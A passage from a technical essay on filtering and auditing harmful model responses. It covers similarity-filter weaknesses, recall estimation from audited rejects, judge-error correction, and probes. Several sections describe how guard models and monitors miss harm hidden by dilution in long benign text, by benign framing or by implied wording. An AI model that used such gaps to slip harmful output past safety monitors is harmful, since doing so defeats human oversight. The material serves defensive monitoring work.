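These are averages over eight general-purpose encoders. The top row is reasonable in itself, since a negated sentence shares the original's topic. But if the original is a harmful seed, a warning against the harm will nearly always outrank harmful text on another topic, and sometimes a close paraphrase of the seed.

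Harmful advice can also avoid words that would identify it as harmful. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?*, studied implied meaning in requests to chat assistants. For example, "I want to order a pizza" could be implied by "I am really hungry" and negated by "I don't want to order pizza". Across four encoders, the original request was closer to the implied version than to the negated one in only 2.0% to 3.9% of cases. When the researchers replaced the implied version with another explicit request for the same thing, the rate rose to between 19% and 24%.

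This is a hard test, because the negated sentence was nearly a copy of the original. When the comparison started from the implied request instead, the encoders placed that request closer to the original than to the negation 67% to 71% of the time. Still, the results suggest that a limescale answer that recommends topping up the descaler with "whatever else is under the sink" could easily score below an answer that warns against bleach by name, because only the second mentions bleach.

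### A little harm in a long response

Many encoders compute a text's embedding by averaging the vectors of its tokens, so a short harmful passage has little effect on the result. Suppose that every harmless token has the vector $b$ and every harmful token has the vector $h$, both of length 1, and that the cosine between them is $c$. If a share $f$ of the tokens is harmful, the cosine between the average and the harmful direction is

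$$\frac{f + (1-f)c}{\sqrt{f^2 + (1-f)^2 + 2f(1-f)c}}$$

With $c = 0.3$, the results are:

| Harmful share of the response | Cosine with the harmful direction |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.300 |
| 5% | 0.347 |
| 20% | 0.499 |
| 50% | 0.806 |
| 100% | 1.000 |

A 12-word sentence about bleach makes up 6% of a 200-word answer, which is close to the 5% row. It raises the score by only 0.047, and a harmless answer on a slightly closer topic, with a cosine of 0.4, would outrank the unsafe one. The formula simplifies what encoders do. They compute each token's vector in context, so one alarming sentence can change the vectors of the tokens around it, and some encoders don't average the vectors.

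Filters that average activations have the same weakness. Kramár and colleagues trained a linear probe that does this to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It missed 13.69% of short attack prompts and 99.13% of attack prompts inside very long stretches of code.

Even guard models that read the whole text miss much more unsafe content when harmless text surrounds it. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short labelled texts inside harmless Wikipedia passages and tested more than a dozen guards. As the total length grew from 256 to 32,768 words, average recall on the unsafe texts fell from 76% to 25%. To test whether length alone caused this, they also filled the same space with repeated copies of the unsafe text. Recall fell only from 85% to 68%, which points to dilution as the main cause. The guards caught 83.5% of unsafe responses that made up at least half of the total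 text, and 33.6% of those that made up less than 0.5%.

*Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang et al., 2026) likewise found that guards detect harmful content less often when it is inside benign training samples.

The kind of added text matters as well as the amount. According to *Reflex-Guard* (2026), which describes an embedding-based prompt classifier, near-gibberish added after a harmful request barely moves the embedding, because the request still supplies most of the meaning. A benign framing, however, moves it into the region between the harmful and benign clusters. A polite refusal before a dangerous procedure could shift a response's embedding in a similar way.

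### Harm unlike any seed

A similarity filter can't find a kind of harm that its seeds don't resemble. If every seed concerns dangerous household advice, a fraudulent email may have a similarity of 0 to all of them. A more accurate encoder wouldn't fix this, because the email and the seeds are about different topics.

Adding one seed per policy category may not be enough. Kim and colleagues took 939 unsafe prompts in 12 categories and checked how many of each prompt's ten nearest neighbours shared its category. The encoders grouped requests for personal information and prompts based on stereotypes fairly well, and did worst on disinformation. That category covers a rumour linking 5G networks to COVID-19, a fake news article about a competitor, and the same comment posted on thousands of websites. A seed based on any one of these would do little to find the other two.

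The seeds also reflect how the team found them. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* reproduces a filter whose harmful examples are 100 requests that the monitored model refused. The filter's original recipe tries to broaden this set by adding harmful requests that the model answered. Because models answer so few of these, the addition made almost no difference, and it did not beat both of the simpler training sets by more than 0.01 in area under the ROC curve for any of the 15 models. Such a set mostly represents harm that the model already refuses and contains almost none of the harmful requests it would answer, which are the ones a team most needs to find.

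A new kind of harm is easy to add to a classifier once somebody has found a few examples of it. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) describes an experiment that left toxic language out of a model's training data. A few labelled examples in the prompt were then enough for stable detection, and the model got no worse at the categories it was trained on. Toxic language is an easy test, because any language model's general training data includes plenty of it. Verma and colleagues' classifier also adapted quickly to requests disguised as code. But somebody has to find the first examples by a method that doesn't depend on similarity to the existing seeds.

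### Responses that are harmful only in view of the prompt

"Yes, that's fine, go ahead" is a safe answer to "Can I leave the descaler on for an hour?" but a dangerous one to "Can I add bleach to the descaler?" *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (2021) calls this context-sensitive unsafety and gives the example of "I think so", which is harmless on its own but not as a reply to a racist claim.

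If the filter embeds only the response, "Yes, that's fine, go ahead" gets the same vector and score whether it answers a harmless request or a harmful one. No threshold or classifier trained on those vectors can separate the two cases, however much training data there is, because the response text doesn't contain the information that distinguishes them.

Short agreements most clearly depend on the prompt for their meaning, but longer responses can too. A user might set up a code in which innocent words stand for dangerous ones, and the answer could then look like a soup recipe. Cunningham and colleagues cite coded language and substitutions as reasons to judge a response together with its prompt.

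### What a trained classifier can recover

Two embeddings can have a high cosine similarity and still contain the information needed to tell a harmful response from a safe one, unless the harm depends on the prompt. Suppose a harmful answer has the embedding (0.99, 0.14) and a similar safe answer has (0.99, −0.14). Their cosine similarity is 0.96 because the large first component, which might represent the topic, outweighs the small second one. A classifier that uses only the second component would separate them.

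Cao showed that something like this happens with negation. For a sentence, a paraphrase and a negation, each component of the embedding contributes a certain amount to the gap between the two similarities. Cao averaged each component's contribution over a set of training examples, giving $\bar v_k$ for component $k$, and then weighted the components by

$$w_k = \frac{e^{a \bar v_k}}{\sum_i e^{a \bar v_i}}$$

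The constant $a$ controls how strongly the weights favour components that respond to negation. The encoders stay unchanged. On a harder test, in which an encoder has to pick the true paraphrase from three sentences that mix negations and antonyms, 200 training examples raised average accuracy from 59% to 74% (chance is 33%). The embeddings therefore contained information about negation that plain cosine similarity mostly failed to capture. The encoders still got about a quarter of the questions wrong, so some of the information may be missing, or may be in a form that weighting single components can't recover.

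Language models show a similar gap between what they represent and how they answer. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports that the models it tested, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, changed their answers only 28.9% to 62.6% of the time when a question was negated. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that models respond to negation internally even when their answers are wrong. A classifier trained on activations might therefore detect a negation that the model's answer doesn't reflect.

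Small models can evidently learn to tell harmful text from harmless look-alikes. *Reflex-Guard* reports that a classifier trained on embeddings from BGE, one of the encoder families that Cao tested, avoided flagging most harmless look-alikes. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports that a small guard reached an F1 of 92.91 on XSTest, the source of most of Kim and colleagues' pairs. These results don't prove that the unmodified vectors Kim and colleagues tested contain the same distinction.

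A team can also retrain the encoder so that similarity follows harm. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) does this by comparing pairs of texts that share a label with pairs that don't, using the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + \sum_{p}\sum_{n} e^{\lambda(s_n - s_p)}\right)$$

Here $s_p$ is the cosine similarity between two texts with the same label, $s_n$ is the cosine similarity between a harmful text and a benign one, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the differences count. The loss is large whenever a harmful text is closer to a benign one than two texts with the same label are to each other. Training therefore works against the failure described at the start of this section. Lu and colleagues used another contrastive loss inside language models before safety training, so that the models would learn to refuse harmful prompts without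 refusing benign look-alikes.

A classifier can learn only the distinctions that its training data contains. Wang and colleagues' probes, for instance, missed most of the harmful prompts in a dataset they hadn't seen. *HaloGuard 1.0* cites earlier work in which researchers edited documents just enough to reverse their labels. Classifiers trained on either version failed on the other. To train a classifier to distinguish advice to add bleach from a warning against it, a team needs labelled examples of both.

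### Splitting the response and adding the prompt

The simplest fix for dilution is to split a long response into pieces, score each piece, and keep the highest score. In the 5% example, a piece containing only the harmful passage would have a cosine of 1 with the harmful direction, compared with 0.347 for the whole response.

Chen and colleagues tried this on six guards, using pieces of 64 to 512 words. They called a text unsafe if the guard flagged any piece, and chose the piece size separately for each guard and each range of text lengths. Average F1 on their benchmark rose from 65 to 82. The three guards with the lowest initial F1 gained most, while the guard with the highest got slightly worse on two other test sets of long responses.

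Splitting increases false alarms because every piece is another chance to make one. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, it will flag 18% of harmless responses that have 20 pieces. Kramár and colleagues' results show how much the details matter:

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
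| Highest average over any ten consecutive tokens | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Highest single tokens, from a probe trained to average | 0.0% | 43.97% |

The ten-token probe also weights tokens by learned importance, so the windows alone may not explain its success. All three probes learned only from short prompts, and the test didn't include responses. Gains are smaller on short texts. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), which concerns false statements instead of harmful ones, reports that taking the maximum over tokens beat averaging in all 12 comparisons, but by only about two points on average.

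Splitting a response into pieces can also hide harm that depends on more than one piece. Suppose an answer about limescale includes an instruction to leave descaler in the toilet bowl overnight and, much later, an instruction to finish with a cup of bleach. Each is ordinary cleaning advice, but following both is dangerous. Overlapping the pieces helps only if the two instructions are close together, so a team should score the whole response as well as its parts.

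When a response's harm depends on the prompt, the remedy is to embed the two together. Mishra and colleagues' results suggest that a filter needs both. Given only the prompt, four of their retrained classifiers reached an F1 of 0.53 to 0.54 and another only 0.13, whereas Llama Guard 3 reached 0.81 after retraining on prompts with their responses. They also found that adding the response helped only classifiers built to read it. An encoder designed to compare single sentences may therefore gain little from a prompt and response joined together.

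Including the prompt can also bring back the earlier problems. "Can I add bleach to the descaler? Yes, that's fine" and "Can I add bleach to the descaler? No, that's not fine" now have different embeddings, but they share a topic and differ mainly by a negation. A long prompt makes this worse because it adds the same text to every rollout, so the response makes up less of the embedded text. A classifier trained on labelled exchanges may learn the difference, but cosine similarity alone probably won't show it clearly.

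With enough labelled pairs, a team can considerably reduce errors caused by topic and negation. It can also reduce those caused by dilution if it accepts more false alarms. Harm spread across a long response and advice that is only implied remain difficult to catch. Unfamiliar harm is the hardest, because changing the encoder, the score or the length of the pieces can't make up for missing examples.

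### What the classifier inherits

How the filter's misses affect the classifier depends on what the team does with the unselected responses. Suppose 360 of 10,000 rollouts are harmful. Of these, 240 are harmful throughout and 120 have a single harmful sentence in a long answer. The filter selects 80% of the first group and 10% of the second, and a judge then correctly labels every selected response.

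| | Harmful throughout | One harmful sentence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected, labelled harmful | 192 | 12 | 204 |
| Not selected | 48 | 108 | 156 |
| Total | 240 | 120 | 360 |

If the team discards the responses the filter didn't select, the harmful class shrinks from 360 to 204, and the share with a single harmful sentence falls from a third to 6%. The classifier may still learn to catch some responses of this kind because they resemble the other 192, but it has only 12 direct examples to learn from.

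If the team labels everything else safe, 108 of the 120 long answers will be wrongly labelled "safe", and the classifier will learn that such answers are usually safe. This problem would not show up in the overall error rate, because the 156 mislabelled responses make up only about 1.6% of the safe class. Random errors at that rate would do little damage, but most of these errors involve one kind of harm.

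Choosing the test data with the same filter would hide the problem. Suppose the classifier catches 95% of responses that are harmful throughout and 10% of those with one harmful sentence. Its recall would be 90% on the 204 responses that the filter selected, but 67% on all 360.

A judge may not correct these errors, even if it reads everything. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) reports that language models became worse at picking out a fixed number of harmful sentences as the number of harmless ones grew. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) was designed to vary the length, proportion and position of harmful text. People labelled the responses because automatic labelling tools, including Llama Guard, were too sensitive to those same factors to measure the effect.

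It is safer to treat responses the filter did not select as unlabelled, and to take the safe class from responses that somebody has checked. Reviewers should check long answers both in pieces and as a whole. They should also check some responses that the filter scored low, which the team also needs to estimate how many harmful responses the filter missed.

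## How can the missed responses be counted and recovered?

The harmful responses a similarity filter misses are all among those it rejected, so reviewers can't count them by reading the ones it selected. Suppose a filter selects 3,000 of 100,000 responses, and reviewers find that 2,400 of the 3,000 are harmful. Its precision is 80%, however many harmful responses are among the other 97,000. Its recall, though, would be 100% if there were none and 19% if there were 10,000. High precision can even be a bad sign, because a team can usually raise it by tightening the threshold, which makes the filter miss more harmful responses.

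### Auditing the rejects

To estimate recall, the team has to read a random sample of the rejects. Say reviewers read 1,000 of them and find 12 harmful. If 1.2% of all 97,000 rejects are harmful, the filter missed about 1,164 responses, and its estimated recall is

$$\frac{2400}{2400 + 97000 \times \frac{12}{1000}} = \frac{2400}{3564} \approx 0.67$$

Twelve is a small count, and another sample of 1,000 might easily contain 8 or 17. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible rates for a proportion $p$ observed in a sample of $n$, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence:

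$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

In this example, the Wilson interval runs from 0.69% to 2.09%, or 667 to 2,023 missed responses, so recall lies between about 54% and 78%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) compared several ways to calculate such ranges for searches of legal documents. The simplest, which assumes errors follow a symmetrical bell curve, was often badly wrong when relevant documents were rare. Webber's preferred method gives a recall of about 55% to 79% here, almost the same as the Wilson result.

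A very small audit tends to overestimate the filter's recall. If 1.2% of the rejected responses are harmful, a sample of 100 has a 30% chance of containing none, and the team would then estimate recall at 100%. But finding none in 100 is compatible with a harmful rate of about 3%, and so with recall as low as 45%. The average estimate can also be too high. In one of Webber's examples, true recall is 25%, but estimates from 100 selected and 100 rejected documents average 31%.

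Precise estimates take a lot of reading. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), measuring recall to within five percentage points requires a random sample containing about 385 relevant documents, which means reading 38,500 documents if 1% are relevant. The team in the example has already read everything the filter selected, so it would need to read only about 6,200 of the responses it rejected.

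### Sampling where misses are likely

The team can narrow the interval without reading more responses if it knows roughly where the misses are. Suppose 7,000 of the 97,000 rejects scored just below the threshold and 90,000 scored far below it. A simple random sample of 1,000 would include only about 72 from the near group. Suppose reviewers instead read 200 from the near group and find 27 harmful, then read 800 from the far group and find 2 harmful.

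| Group | Rejects | Read | Harmful | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 7,000 | 200 | 27 | 945 |
| Far below it | 90,000 | 800 | 2 | 225 |
| Total | 97,000 | 1,000 | 29 | 1,170 |

The recall estimate is still 67%, but the interval shrinks to roughly 56% to 74%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the two harmful responses in the far group, each of which represents about 112 others. Grouping by length or topic works the same way, and the causes listed in the previous section suggest which groups to use, such as long answers and topics with no seed. Grouping helps only if the share of harmful responses differs between groups.

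Importance sampling takes this further by giving each response its own chance of selection. A response that is five times as likely to enter the sample counts for a fifth as much in the estimate, which keeps the estimate unbiased. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combined this with grouping to estimate classifiers' error rates on six datasets of tables and images. On handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong about 1% of the time, 100 labels gave an estimate as precise as nine times as many randomly sampled labels would. On credit records, the gain was equivalent to only 1.4 times as many labels. On a breast cancer dataset, importance sampling without grouping did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores that guided it were poor.

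For this reason, a team shouldn't use the filter's similarity scores to set these chances. Harmful responses unlike any seed would almost never be sampled, and when one was, it might stand for thousands. Scores from a small language model would be a better guide, though every reject should still have a reasonable chance of selection.

### When the auditor makes mistakes

A language model acting as judge could read far more rejects than people can, but its errors distort the estimate badly when harm is rare. If $\theta$ is the true share of harmful responses, $q_1$ the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and $q_0$ the share of safe ones that it passes, then the share it flags overall is

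$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) uses this equation to show that the flagged share can be trusted without correction only if the judge is perfect. With $\theta$ at 1.2%, a judge that catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones would flag 2.07% of the rejects. The team would conclude that the filter had missed about 2,006 responses instead of 1,164, and that its recall was 54%. A judge that caught only half of the missed harmful responses and raised no false alarms would make the filter look better than it is, with an estimated recall of 80%.

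Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives a correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends estimating $q_0$ and $q_1$ from responses that people have also labelled, and derives an interval that includes the uncertainty in both. At low rates of harm, nearly all of that extra uncertainty comes from $q_0$. If a team estimated the 1% false-alarm rate from 200 safe responses, that estimate would contribute more than twice as much to the variance as the audit of 1,000 rejects. The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the labelled responses as on the audited rejects. That is doubtful if people label clear-cut examples, because the harm that gets past a filter is often hard to recognise.

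It is simpler to have people read everything the judge flags in the audit. In a sample of 1,000, they would read about 21 responses and confirm about 11. Estimated recall would be 70%, close to the true 67%. The remaining error comes from harmful responses the judge didn't flag, which the team can find only by having people read some of the unflagged responses.

### A loose filter followed by a judge

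Once the team has estimated how many harmful responses it is missing, it can lower the threshold and use a judge to sort the larger selection. In the example, including the whole near group would add 7,000 responses and raise recall to about 94%. If the judge then recognised 90% of the harmful responses among the 7,000, recall would be 91%. Even a better judge could not recover responses in the far group, because they would never reach it.

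The team can also use the audit to set the threshold. In the simple random audit, each of the 12 misses represents 97 responses. To bring estimated recall above 90%, the team would lower the threshold until it caught the nine highest-scoring misses. The remaining three would represent about 291 missed responses. *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy* (2025) addresses the general problem by using a fixed budget of expensive labels to choose a cutoff on a cheap model's scores that meets a recall or precision target.

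The target has to be recall, because overall accuracy hardly reflects misses when harm is rare. *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows this effect in a comparison of four systems that reduce calls to a large language model by using a score that needs little compute. When 10% of the documents were positive, the systems' F1 differed by more than 20 points on two datasets, although the accuracy of two of the systems hardly changed with the share of positives.

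Their study also compared embeddings with small language models as the source of the low-compute score. Across ten collections of documents, a small language model's answers generally ranked documents better than a small network trained on embeddings. In one family of models, the embedding system met a 95% accuracy target in 850 of 1,000 runs and avoided about half of the calls to the large model. The best system built on a small language model met the target in 982 runs and avoided 83% of the calls. Accuracy here means agreement with the large model, and the questions covered topics such as court rulings and game reviews, so the figures may not carry over to harm.

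A collection of this size may not need a cheap filter before the judge. Judging all 97,000 rejected responses would cost roughly $130 at the judge's price per item in the probe-based attribution study described earlier. A filter is worth using when there are many millions of responses or the judge is a much more expensive model.

Combining two filters doesn't always beat the better one. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's comparison of methods for removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written policy, reached an F1 of 0.96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples reached 0.94. Anthropic tested both on synthetic documents because it had no labelled real ones. The harmless documents were answers to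 ordinary science questions. For the harmful ones, a version of the model trained only to be helpful answered questions from a test of dangerous knowledge. A classifier could do well on such data partly by recognising the source of the questions.

The ranking didn't hold on real data. Running the large model on everything would have taken too much compute, so Chen, Tucker and colleagues tried the small classifier alone and the small classifier followed by the prompted large one. They then trained new models on the filtered text. The two-step filter slightly increased the new models' dangerous knowledge. Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered accuracy on questions about dangerous topics from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. The researchers suspect that real documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that labelled examples convey a subtle definition of harm better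 than a prompt does. Whatever the cause, a gap of 0.02 in F1 on synthetic data was a poor basis for choosing a filter.

### Adding the misses to the seed set

The team can also use the 12 harmful responses from the audit as new seeds. If one of them is a fake invoice, adding it should bring in other fraudulent emails that the household-chemistry seeds could not match. The team then reruns the filter, has people or a judge check the new matches, and uses the confirmed examples as seeds for another round.

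This works well when the harmful examples form connected groups. *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (2020) tested a similar procedure on images. The procedure started from 20 or 50 known examples and searched only the near neighbours of already labelled images. With a limit of 10,000 labels, it found about as many examples of the rare concept as a search of the whole collection.

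The audit can miss an entire kind of harm. If the rejects include 50 harmful responses of one unfamiliar kind, a random sample of 1,000 has a 60% chance of containing none. A sample of 5,000 lowers that chance to 7%. Active learning, in which a classifier chooses what people label next, doesn't solve this. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) cites earlier work in which classifiers never selected examples from groups that were absent from their first labelled data, because they confidently misclassified those groups. Overall recall didn't reveal the failure. It is less clear whether today's pretrained models avoid it, so it is prudent to use part of every labelling round for randomly chosen rejects.

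Each round also skews the data towards the responses that are easiest to find. Datasets of abusive posts collected by keyword search have had the same problem. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020), a survey, reports that methods for finding more abusive examples skewed the topics and groups that the data covered. In *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022), a comparison of three datasets, the one that relied most on keywords had the smallest share of real abuse among its offensive posts. Similarity search is less literal than keyword search, but it has the same tendency. A team can limit the skew by recording which seed brought in each response and capping the number of responses per seed.

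The team needs a new audit sample after each change to the filter. Once the 12 misses are added to its seeds, the filter will find those 12, so the old sample would overstate its recall. Using one sample both to decide when to stop and to report the result has a similar effect, which *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) calls sequential bias.

### Replacing the threshold with a trained classifier

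With enough labelled examples, a team can train a classifier to replace the similarity score. Studies usually compare such classifiers by AUROC, the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The curve plots the share of harmful responses flagged against the share of safe ones flagged as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest. As in earlier sections, the AUROC is the chance that a random harmful text scores above a random safe one. If two harmful responses score 0.9 and 0.4 and two safe ones score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four harmful-safe pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75.

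AUROC gives equal weight to all false-alarm rates, including those too high to be useful in practice. Safe responses outnumber harmful ones by 82 to 1 among the example's rejects, so a threshold that flags even 10% of the safe ones would give reviewers at least eight false alarms for every harmful response it catches. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) therefore uses a version of AUROC that covers only false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10% and spaces them logarithmically, so that the lowest rates count for more.

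Researchers looked for ways to detect prompts asking about biological weapons with little extra compute, by reusing what a language model had already computed. Their detectors read only the prompts, not the responses. They trained the detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful, and tested them on harmless prompts and about 6,500 harmful ones, including 2,500 collected from human testers. Retraining only the last layer of the main model worked slightly better than a separate classifier that used a quarter of the main model's compute. The best linear probes did better than a separate classifier using 2% of that compute and worse than one using 9%. A probe that averaged over the prompt did worse than the smallest classifier tested.

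*Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) extended the test to responses. Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers tried to get help with weapons. To compare the detectors fairly, they set each threshold to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. A probe on Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed the smaller of two fine-tuned classifiers and nearly matched the larger, which they built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe also flagged more harmless science questions.

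Averaging the probe's score with the larger classifier's worked better than using either alone or averaging the two classifiers' scores. The classifiers' scores agreed more closely with each other than with the probe's, which suggests that the probe makes different mistakes. Responses on which a probe and a text classifier disagree are therefore good candidates for human review.

A probe's scores can also be used to choose which cases to send to a language model. Kramár and colleagues accepted their probe's classification when its score was very high or very low and sent the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of prompts sent on, the combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margins of error were wide. A cheaper version, which cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything, still did better than Flash alone. The lower cutoff is a risk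 for a team looking for misses, because the language model never checks harmful cases that the probe scores below it.

### How much a few examples help

A few examples from the data a classifier will be used on can improve it considerably. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations in which a mistake could have serious consequences. This differs from detecting harm, since an urgent medical question is high-stakes but innocent. They trained the probes on about 8,000 synthetic examples and tested them on six outside datasets labelled by GPT-4o. They removed ambiguous cases and kept equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes examples.

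McKenzie and colleagues report that the best probes had a mean AUROC of about 0.91. Adding 32 labelled examples from the target data raised it to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97. Half of the added examples were high-stakes, so a comparable set of 32 for a harm classifier would need 16 harmful responses. Finding that many among the example's rejects would mean reading about 1,300 of them at random.

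Despite the 0.91 score, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language model.

The audit in the example produced 12 harmful responses and 988 safe ones. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) studied this kind of imbalance, using spam emails and dishonest answers as the rare class. With one to ten positive examples, training on all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) instead of equal numbers of positives and negatives raised mean AUROC by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. Recall at a 1% false-alarm rate rose by 9 and 3 percentage points. The team should therefore keep all 988 safe responses, although the extra negatives in the study slightly reduced recall on text messages, a kind of spam absent from the training data.

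They also had GPT-4o mini write more spam. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling them with real spam. Multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, probably because the probes learned the generator's style, and some of the generated emails were nearly alike. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, so subtle harm may need more real examples.

### Comparing the cost

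With the running example, we can roughly compare ways to recover the 1,164 misses. The probe's row uses McKenzie and colleagues' rates. The judge again catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. People check every response that either the probe or the judge flags.

| Method | Rejects people read | Harmful responses found | Recall afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read at random | 7,000 | 84 | 70% |
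| Lower the threshold and read the near group | 7,000 | 945 | 94% |
| Lower the threshold and judge the near group | 911 | 851 | 91% |
| Run a probe on all rejects | 1,459 | 501 | 81% |
| Run a judge on all rejects | 2,006 | 1,048 | 97% |

The probe and the judge would probably do worse than this, since responses that one filter misses tend to be hard for other filters to catch too. The near group's good result assumes that four fifths of the misses scored just below the threshold. If most of the misses were unlike any seed, lowering the threshold would recover few of them, and running a judge on everything would be the only efficient method in the table.

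### Test data that the filter didn't choose

The audited responses also make a good test set for the finished classifier, provided that they stay out of training and count in proportion to what they represent. Suppose the test set has 300 of the 3,000 selected responses, of which 240 are harmful, and the 1,000 audited rejects, of which 12 are. The classifier catches 228 of the 240 and 3 of the 12. Counted equally, that is 231 of 252, a recall of 92%. But each selected response stands for 10 others like it and each reject for 97, so the proper estimate is

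$$\frac{228 \times 10 + 3 \times 97}{240 \times 10 + 12 \times 97} = \frac{2571}{3564} \approx 0.72$$

Recall is an estimated 72% when the test set includes responses the filter rejected. A test set drawn only from the selected responses would have put it at 95%. The 72% estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 12 harmful responses that the filter missed.

A judge can hide misses in the same way. If it fails to recognise some kind of harm, it will label responses containing that harm as safe in the training data, the audit and the test set. The classifier will learn to pass them, and the test will count each one as correct. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their work on cyber misuse. A language model produces their labels, and they exclude any text it didn't label from both the training and the evaluation of their probe. Using a second judge from another developer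 may expose some of these errors. To find the rest, people have to read responses that every model labelled safe.

Even a perfect audit covers only the responses the team sampled. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that some queries produce harmful outputs only after 10,000 or more samples. If a prompt fails once in 10,000 attempts, 64 rollouts have a 0.6% chance of including a failure. The paper's remedy is to sample from a less safe model that fails in similar ways, then weight each output by how likely the original model is to produce it. This gives an estimate of how often the original model fails and supplies examples of failures the team would otherwise almost never collect.
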